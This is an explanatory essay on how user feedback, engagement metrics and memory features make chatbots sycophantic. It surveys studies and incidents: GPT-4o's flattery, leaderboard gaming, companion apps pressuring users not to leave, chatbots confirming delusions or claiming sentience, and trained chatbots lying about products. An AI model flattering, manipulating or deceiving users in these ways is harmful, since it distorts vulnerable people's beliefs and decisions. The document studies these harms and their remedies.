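OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in January 2026 the company reduced the default time its GPT-5.2 reasoning model spent on a question, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It made another small reduction in February after further testing. Users notice a delay more easily than a loss of accuracy. OpenAI says it is looking for the best balance between speed and quality, and users can choose a longer thinking time.

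In March 2026, OpenAI said an update to GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. The update removed unnecessary caveats and, according to OpenAI, made answers more accurate. Less than two weeks later, another update reduced "teaser-style" phrases such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI did not explain where these phrases came from. They could have helped keep people talking, but the model could also have learned them from advertising and online articles, where they are common.

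### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the new model as less effusively agreeable. Many users found it cold. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model.

OpenAI (2026) later said that these users had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but the restored model was an option for paying subscribers and not the default, so this figure doesn't show how many people would have liked it. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1 per cent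 was still hundreds of thousands of people.

Fortune (2026) describes a small group of users who begged Altman to keep GPT-4o. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. By then, the press had widely reported the model's sycophancy, so many of these users probably knew its reputation and liked it anyway. Their pleas are consistent with both an informed preference for warmth and an attachment that the warmth had created.

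Separate settings let people choose a warmer chatbot without imposing it on everyone. But Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Votes on Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, also produce a public ranking of models. A high rank brings a company publicity, so the votes can affect its decisions even if it never trains on them. The Journal reported that OpenAI followed the rankings closely, and Altman wrote in his December memo that the company should be at the top.

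*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates the score even when the versions are equally good. If chance typically moves each version's score by 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average.

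The researchers also found that training on data from the leaderboard improved a model's results on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, by up to 112 per cent in relative terms. They conclude that models can adapt to this contest without becoming better in general.

Meta's public entry on the leaderboard in April 2025 was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that the company had optimised for conversation. It reached second place, but the version people could download was different and later ranked far lower. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

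The operators had already tried to reduce the influence of appearance on the rankings. In 2024, they introduced style control, which extends the Bradley-Terry rule:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (difference in style)

P is the chance that model A beats model B. The style term covers answer length and the use of headings, bold text and lists, and the data determine the weight, γ, of each feature. A model that wins mainly because it writes longer answers therefore loses some of its advantage. Length had the largest effect, and several models changed rank. The adjustment works only for features that are measured, and the original version did not measure agreement with the user.

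Companies clearly compete for these votes, but there is less evidence that the competition has made the chatbots people actually use more flattering. For example, people who downloaded Meta's Llama 4 didn't receive the version that had won so many votes.

### Training for longer conversations at Chai

Some companion apps make engagement an explicit goal. One is Chai, which offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company's paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), describes a system in which a small open model wrote four candidate replies to each message and a reward model chose the one that users would see.

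The researchers trained the reward model on users' behaviour. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user continued the conversation, in another if the user didn't press the button for a new reply, and in a third only if both were true. The researchers gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
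|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't request a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Replies that prolonged a conversation did not always bring people back, so a company that rewarded only long conversations would have kept fewer users. Someone may continue a conversation to correct a mistake or complain, whereas someone who asks for a new reply is judging the quality of the previous one.

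Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum four stars in 84 per cent of ratings, and a reward model that predicted four stars made no clear difference to conversation length. A model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars increased length by 8.7 per cent, so avoiding bad replies lengthened conversations more than seeking perfect ones did.

Irvine and colleagues show that rewarding engagement increases it among users of a real product. They did not measure whether people became lonelier, happier or more dependent. Some of the increase may have come from better stories and more consistent characters, which users have good reason to like. A follow-up paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), again compared chatbots by how many users they kept and how much time each visitor spent.

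### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Users who are about to leave are a problem for a company that wants longer conversations on its app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps responded to goodbyes. They used GPT-4o to write a user's side of a short conversation, sent a goodbye after four exchanges, and collected 200 replies from each app.

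| App | Replies that used emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot said it would suffer, hinted at something worth staying for, or described physically holding the user back. The first five apps used such tactics in an average of 37 per cent of farewells, the figure given in the paper's abstract. This average leaves out Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing. The farewells came from the researchers' simulated users, although the abstract calls them "real farewells".

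De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, chose a goodbye message and received one of six replies. They could leave or continue. On average, people stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages after the chatbot replied with an ordinary goodbye. They stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages after it said it had one more thing to say. Each of the other four tactics also prolonged the conversation.

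Curiosity explained the increase in messages when the chatbot hinted at something more, and anger explained some of the increase for every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain it. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to the pressure to stay. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, often politely. A system that treats every reply as a sign of interest would count these replies as successes.

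The tactics also have drawbacks for companies. In a later experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to criticise it to others. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effects. A company that measures engagement only in the minutes after a user says goodbye would miss these effects.

These studies don't show how the apps acquired the tactics. Chai is the only one of the six that they describe as trained to keep conversations going, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used pressure. Its system may have changed since 2023, and the other companies may also train for engagement. The researchers picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, so some of the clingy behavior may have come from fiction or from the instructions that define a character. Users could also have made it more common by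 choosing dramatic characters over calm ones.

### What Claude's users rated highly

The GPT-4o episode concerned one update, and the goodbye study looked at companionship apps. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined a general-purpose chatbot over a larger number of conversations. Most of this work took place at Anthropic, and Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in preference data.

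The researchers sampled 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment potential, their term for the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest. Severe cases included Claude confirming a delusion, becoming the user's only moral authority, and making many of the user's decisions.

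They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The table gives the frequencies from the first sample, some of them taken from a chart in Anthropic's summary. It also compares the thumbs-up rates in the second sample with the average for all rated conversations.

| Possible distortion of | Moderate | Severe | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate when distortion seems to have occurred |
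|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort a user's beliefs. Rates were highest for relationships and lifestyle, where about 8 per cent of conversations had moderate or severe potential. Sycophantic validation was the most common way of distorting beliefs. Users often asked for the influence themselves, for example by requesting a message to a partner, which they then sent with little or no change.

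Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, so the topics alone don't explain the high ratings. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Users may have liked the clear writing or practical help in a flagged conversation more than the validation. The result still suggests that training on the ratings wouldn't steer a model away from such conversations. It doesn't show that Anthropic trains Claude on these ratings or that the ratings caused the behaviour.

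Lower ratings after people acted on Claude's advice are weaker evidence for using delayed feedback than they seem, because the researchers identified many of these cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". People who regret sending a message tend to give lower ratings. Those who had adopted false beliefs rarely expressed regret and still rated their conversations highly. A later rating would not help in those cases unless the person had discovered the mistake by then.

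Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, whose training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, shared the users' preferences. They generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to lead to disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 answers to each, and the researchers used the reward model's scores to select the best. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

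In terms of Shapira and colleagues' formula, the covariance between disempowerment and reward was close to zero. The reward model therefore neither reproduced the preference in the raw ratings nor corrected the chatbot's existing behaviour. The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The AI grader was also inconsistent, and random errors in its labels could have hidden a modest preference in either direction.

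The frequencies also depend on an AI grader. Its ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A grader that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human had chosen "severe". Severe distortions of beliefs are also so rare that if the grader wrongly reported one in every 2,000 conversations, false alarms would make up about two thirds of the cases it reported.

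The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell whether anyone came to harm. People who rate answers may differ from those who don't, and they tend to rate answers that are unusually good or bad. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the study, particularly after May 2025, around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to either model, since the kinds of people who give ratings, and what they are willing to discuss, may also have changed. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

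### Learned, selected or designed

A chatbot may flatter people because it learned to do so from feedback, because the company selected a flattering version, or because someone designed it that way. If the model learned flattery from ratings, retraining it without them should reduce the flattery. If product tests selected it, the winning version should have been more flattering than its rivals before users saw any of them. If designers wanted it, there should be instructions or plans for it.

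Some evidence supports each explanation for GPT-4o. OpenAI added a reward based on ratings, though it has not published a comparison with and without that reward. Staff thought HH was too flattering before its release, but user tests favoured it. The evidence of design is weaker. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted what he said was the update's system prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone. OpenAI said that changing the system prompt had reduced much of the harm. But a new instruction can suppress flattery that came from training, so the reduction doesn't show that the old instruction caused it.

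OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT warm, but its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. Most likely, the company wanted a friendly chatbot, and training and selection based on user reactions made it friendlier than intended.

Some employees had seen such risks coming. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

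### Pressure to be less flattering

Companies also have reasons to limit flattery. Public ridicule helped end the April update within days. But flattery mainly harms a company's reputation when people notice it. OpenAI restored the milder March version as the default and didn't replace it with a less validating model until August, after reports of users who had become delusional during long conversations.

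Business customers may put steadier pressure on developers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. OpenAI also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained customers in coding and business. Calcalist's *Code red* reports that OpenAI planned to shift its focus to these markets. A company that buys a coding tool can check whether the code runs, so flattery should matter less to it. But a developer can tune its business and consumer products differently, and missing user targets gives it another reason to please consumers.

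Employees can also test for sycophancy before users see a model. Anthropic had such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whereas OpenAI added one to its release process only after the April update. OpenAI also promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content that broke or might break OpenAI's rules. That case did not involve sycophancy, but it shows that the company sometimes acts on evidence other than popularity.

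Such tests help only if they detect the relevant behaviour and managers act on the results. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, standard sycophancy tests barely detected serious harm to a small group of users. Competition can make managers less willing to delay a release. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI on LM Arena, OpenAI's executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, according to the Journal.

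## Memory, long conversations and mutual reinforcement

Most tests of sycophancy use a chatbot that has no information about the user. In everyday use, the chatbot may have weeks of earlier messages and a stored description of the person, and both can change its answers without any further training. Its answers may in turn change what the person believes and types next.

### Adapting to one person without retraining

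A model's weights stay the same while people use it, but its answers also depend on the context, which is all the text the software supplies before the model replies: the company's hidden instructions, the conversation so far and sometimes notes about the user. Memory software makes these notes by extracting short statements from conversations. It later retrieves the ones that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt.

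Suppose a woman complains in March that her sister never visits, and the chatbot points out that the sister has a newborn. The software stores the note "User's sister neglects her". In June, the woman asks whether to invite her sister to a party, and the chatbot answers with that note in its context. Her complaint has become background information, although nobody has changed the model.

In experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned during training to exploit gullible users. Mutual reinforcement requires only that a model generally tend to fit its answers to its context, though notes about a user would also help a model that had learned to target gullible users.

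### Sycophancy with and without a history

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 students at American colleges to use GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

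| | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversation (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The paper's abstract gives the changes as percentages, but they are percentage points, so Gemini's rate rose from 30 per cent to roughly 75. In three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation the researchers drew it from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. Unrelated conversations with nothing about the student also raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models, so part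 of the effect has little to do with the person. The researchers built the profiles themselves because they had no access to commercial chatbots' memory features.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with 14 models and invented users. Placing a user's profile directly before that user's message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, and a long run of unrelated science and coding questions slightly reduced agreement. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from those who seemed most open to it.

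Personalisation can increase one kind of sycophancy while reducing another. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), most of the nine models tested gave more emotional validation when their replies were personalised. Personalisation also made them accept the user's description of the problem less often when giving open-ended advice.

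### Notes that keep the mistake and lose the correction

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory systems. They generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a misconception, then asked a model a related question. They measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it answered correctly without any context.

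On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 per cent of the time when it had the full earlier conversation. With notes from the three memory systems instead, it switched 18.1, 34.3 and 41.2 per cent of the time. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where the rate rose from 1.1 per cent to between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent. This may be partly because a model can treat a user's moral principle as the standard to apply, which makes less sense for a question about chemistry.

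Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to how memory systems extract notes. The worst system, Mem0, mostly recorded what the user had said. In the example of the two sisters, its notes would include the complaint but omit the newborn baby. With Mem0's notes, the model switched about as often when the chatbot had criticised the misconception (42.1 per cent) as when it had supported it (43.7 per cent). If the user had accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9 per cent.

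The researchers then replaced Mem0's notes with summaries that covered both sides of the conversation. The switching rate on moral questions fell from 41 to 12.8 per cent, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of remembering facts. Memory can therefore be useful without making a model so sycophantic, although these summaries had no way to resolve contradictions as a user's history grew.

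### People who take on a system's bias

Systems also influence their users. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition system trained on their answers gave that answer for 65 per cent of new sets.

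The system exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", it labelled every set "more sad". When there is no pattern to find, always giving the more common answer gets the most labels right. Training the system on accurate labels with the same slight majority did not enlarge the bias.

Another 50 people then judged faces, saw the system's answer and could change their own. Before the experiment, they answered "more sad" 50 per cent of the time. During it, the answers they gave before seeing the system's were "more sad" 56 per cent of the time on average, and 61 per cent in the final block. People who saw other people's answers showed no such change. When the researchers told participants that the system was a person, it influenced them less but still made them more biased.

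In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a group of moving dots was going to the right. An algorithm whose estimates were on average 25 percentage points too high shifted people's estimates by about 2 points, and they underestimated its effect on them. In a third experiment, people looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men. Afterwards, they picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent before.

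None of these systems held a conversation. A chatbot might influence people more than they did because it can give reasons, or less because people can question it. The researchers also did not train a new system on the last group's answers, so they demonstrated one round of the loop and not a continuing spiral.

### How selected evidence can mislead a rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly and starts out undecided about a claim. In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks the piece that best supports the opinion the user just stated.

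Suppose a man wonders whether a colleague is trying to get him fired. She isn't. A piece of evidence, such as a short email or a greeting in the corridor, looks hostile with probability 0.6 if she is against him and 0.4 if she is not. He starts at 50 per cent, and the chatbot reports something that looks hostile. If he assumes that it picked at random, his new probability is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

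Now suppose the chatbot never lies but always favours the opinion he states. When he voices suspicion, it reports hostile-looking evidence unless both pieces look friendly. The chance of this is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if she is innocent and 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if she is not. Had he known how the chatbot picks, his new probability would have been

(0.5 × 0.84) / (0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.64) ≈ 0.57

The error of three points is small, but it recurs, and his growing suspicion affects what he types. When he voices suspicion, 64 per cent of reports look hostile and 36 per cent friendly. When he voices trust, 84 per cent look friendly and 16 per cent hostile. If *p* is his current belief that she is against him, the average report pushes him further from the truth when

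*p* × (0.64 − 0.36) > (1 − *p*) × (0.84 − 0.16)

This holds once *p* is above about 0.71. Three hostile-looking reports in a row take him from 50 to 77 per cent, past that threshold. Once he has heard 12 more hostile reports than friendly ones, he is over 99 per cent sure.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the simulated users became at least 99 per cent sure of a false claim. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent evidence, half of the users did. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence made this outcome rarer but did not eliminate it.

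These users reason correctly but wrongly assume that the chatbot picks its evidence impartially. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how sycophantic it was. Far fewer of these users spiralled, but sycophancy still made spiralling more common. For them, a chatbot that selected true evidence was more dangerous than one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

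Bayes' rule limits this remaining risk. Of the informed users who start out 50 per cent sure of a false claim, at most 1 in 99 can ever become 99 per cent sure of it, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from the mistaken assumption, which is easy to make about a product sold as a source of information. A user can be misled without wishful thinking or careless reasoning. But the model leaves out friends, newspapers and other sources that might correct someone between conversations.

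### Guessing a rule with a chatbot's help

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar mechanism on 557 people, using a version of Wason's number game. Participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot then showed them two more sets of numbers, and they could revise their guess after each. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even.

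| The chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

As in Wason's experiment, examples that fitted a guess could not show that the guess was too narrow. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that when examples come from users' own guesses, each rational user grows more confident in the rule they guessed, but the average belief in each possible rule across many such users stays the same.

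The ordinary chatbot had no instruction to confirm people's guesses, but its results were close to those of the chatbot that had one. A fifth version, instructed to praise participants enthusiastically, had a discovery rate of 11.8 per cent, so adding praise did not make discovery rarer. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts changed opinions more than validation did.

The game took about five minutes and had little at stake, and people may be more careful with beliefs that matter to them. In the group with random numbers, 16 per cent dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose examples fitted their guess. This makes the groups harder to compare, though it seems unlikely to explain such a large difference in confidence.

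### Delusions linked to chatbot use

A delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly despite conflicting evidence. The press often calls cases involving chatbots "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, people in the reported cases tend to start by using the chatbot for practical tasks and move on to personal questions. The chatbot's agreement then strengthens an unusual belief until the person loses touch with reality.

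Chandra and colleagues cite press reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths. In one case, an accountant with no history of mental illness came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine, a drug that can itself distort a person's sense of reality.

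Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21 per cent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue much longer after expressions of romantic interest.

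Many of the 19 people came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so the study can't show how common such conversations are. Companies are better placed to estimate that. Anthropic's study of Claude counted conversations that could severely distort a user's beliefs, but that category is much broader than delusion. Moore and colleagues note that OpenAI has also estimated how many of its users show signs of mental health problems. Even an accurate count, though, would include people who would have become ill without using a chatbot.

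### Cause or prior illness

Doctors' case reports show how hard it is to separate a chatbot's effect from other causes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed him with psychosis. The chatbot can't have caused his illness, though it may have interfered with his recovery. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient who had a drug-induced manic episode, during which a chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

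Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, but she also had a fever and a fast heartbeat and had not slept at all for a week, so a physical illness could have contributed.

Delusions have long featured the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper about patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. Unlike a radio, a chatbot replies, so *Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes that it and the user can amplify each other's beliefs. In 300 simulated conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other, but a model played the user. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)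 psychosis*, suggest that sycophancy interacts with vulnerabilities people already have. If so, the chatbot and prior illness would both contribute in many cases.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of a two-way loop in real conversations. It also used logs from 19 people. The researchers built a statistical model that used earlier messages to predict whether the next one would endorse a delusion. The model fit significantly worse when they left out the chatbot's influence on the person. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and was the larger of the two after about two turns. The greatest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which tended to keep delusional themes going. Starting a new conversation might therefore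 help, unless memory notes carry the delusion over.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns over time do not prove causation. For example, a sleepless night could make a person's messages more delusional for hours, whatever the chatbot wrote. The labels may also exaggerate the link. The AI that labeled each message could see the three before it, so a delusional chatbot reply might have made an ambiguous user message look delusional too. An experiment that exposed vulnerable people to a validating chatbot would give stronger evidence, but it would be unethical.

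### Loops that correct beliefs

Accurate information can build up through the same loops. When people in Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they had learned to judge better rather than copied its answers. Bensal and colleagues found that a user's correct beliefs could also help a model fix its mistakes. When given the earlier conversation or notes from it, the model corrected 38 to 43 per cent of its wrong answers on science and medicine.

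A sycophantic chatbot can still improve decisions if it knows more than the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that the standard model was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it brought people's choices closer together on average and made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. A more sycophantic version brought choices together less. The paper found little evidence that competition or users' choices push companies towards more harmful sycophancy, though it says politics and conflicts between groups may be different.

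*AI Psychosis* (2026) found that long exchanges with a chatbot can increase delusion-related language, but that giving the model a score for that language at every turn reduced or reversed the increase.

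## Changing the training signal, the product measures and the law

A company can keep its users' biases out of its chatbot by changing who rates the answers and when, correcting the reward it calculates from the ratings, or holding back a model that fails a test. Each of these can mean overriding what some users like, and the law leaves most of the decisions to companies.

### Other raters and less weight on ratings

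One option is to have people other than the user rate the chatbot's responses. These independent raters get no pleasure from praise of the tenant's letter. Shapira and colleagues expect independent ratings to produce less sycophantic models, but they haven't tested this. But independent raters share many popular misconceptions, and they know less than the user about the situation, so they can't tell, for example, whether a sister who never visits is neglectful or has a newborn.

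A company can also give users' ratings less weight. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends this where user satisfaction conflicts with correcting the user. In Meta's experiment with hearts, giving them less weight did less damage to helpfulness, but the chatbot still said goodbye too often.

Ignoring ratings would also mean ignoring complaints, many of which are justified. Companies can use complaints to test a model instead of to reward it. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on how the company tested the model, describes a test that uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The model answers again, and another model with web access checks the new answers. The complaints only determine which conversations are included, so a mistaken one does little damage. But the test can't include errors that users never noticed.

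### Ratings after the outcome is known

People usually rate advice before they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots on ratings that came after the outcome. Their main setting was a shop in which the chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. They scored each customer's result as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
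- −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three has it. The chatbot claims that one does, and the customer is 95 per cent sure that this is true. If the price also seems to be the lowest for an 8K set, the purchase looks worth

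0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9

An honest answer would lead to no purchase and a score of 0, so an immediate rating favours the lie. Once the television arrives, the customer knows the purchase was worth −1, so a rating given then favours honesty.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate them. The simulation can be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by raising false hopes.

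The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 people. They had trained one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome, with a language model playing the customer in both cases.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
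| Average result for the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Customers of the first chatbot would have done better on average by buying nothing. But people initially rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a company that looked only at early ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one.

The method had little effect on flattery in general. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the model trained on later ratings 0.667. People can also discover a missing feature much more easily than bad advice about a quarrel.

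Later ratings can also be misleading, because people tend to judge a decision by its result even when the result was due to luck. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over many ratings, but rare disasters barely change the average. If a chatbot tells people not to bother with a smoke alarm, nearly all of them will later report that nothing went wrong. If one person in a thousand loses their house to a fire, that person's rating lowers the average on a five-point scale by at most 0.004.

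### Penalties for agreement

A developer can also keep the ratings unchanged and subtract a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a user's mistake. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) built a version of this in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect signs of sycophancy inside the reward model. Penalising those signs made several open models less sycophantic.

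In theory, the right penalty differs from prompt to prompt. Calculating each one would take too much computing power, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts on which the user is wrong. This penalty keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but it will be too weak for some prompts and unnecessary for others, where the reward model already scores correction above agreement.

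The penalty also depends on how well the developer can detect agreement. If the detector makes mistakes, training may teach the model to exploit them.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias towards agreeing with users directly from reward models, with inconsistent results. One reward model switched to the user's wrong answer less often on a general knowledge test (down from 50.0 to 36.2 per cent of cases) but more often on school mathematics (up from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent).

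### AI judges and written principles

Constitutional AI uses another model to judge responses according to written principles. That model has no personal stake in the conversation, but it can lack the same information a user lacks. In the shopping experiment, a language model produced the immediate ratings using only the information available to the customer, and training on those ratings still led to false claims about products.

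Written criteria can also favour longer answers. OpenAI's health tests award points for meeting criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. On the version for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 56.6 to 54.0. Training on unadjusted scores would reward padding even if no human rater liked it.

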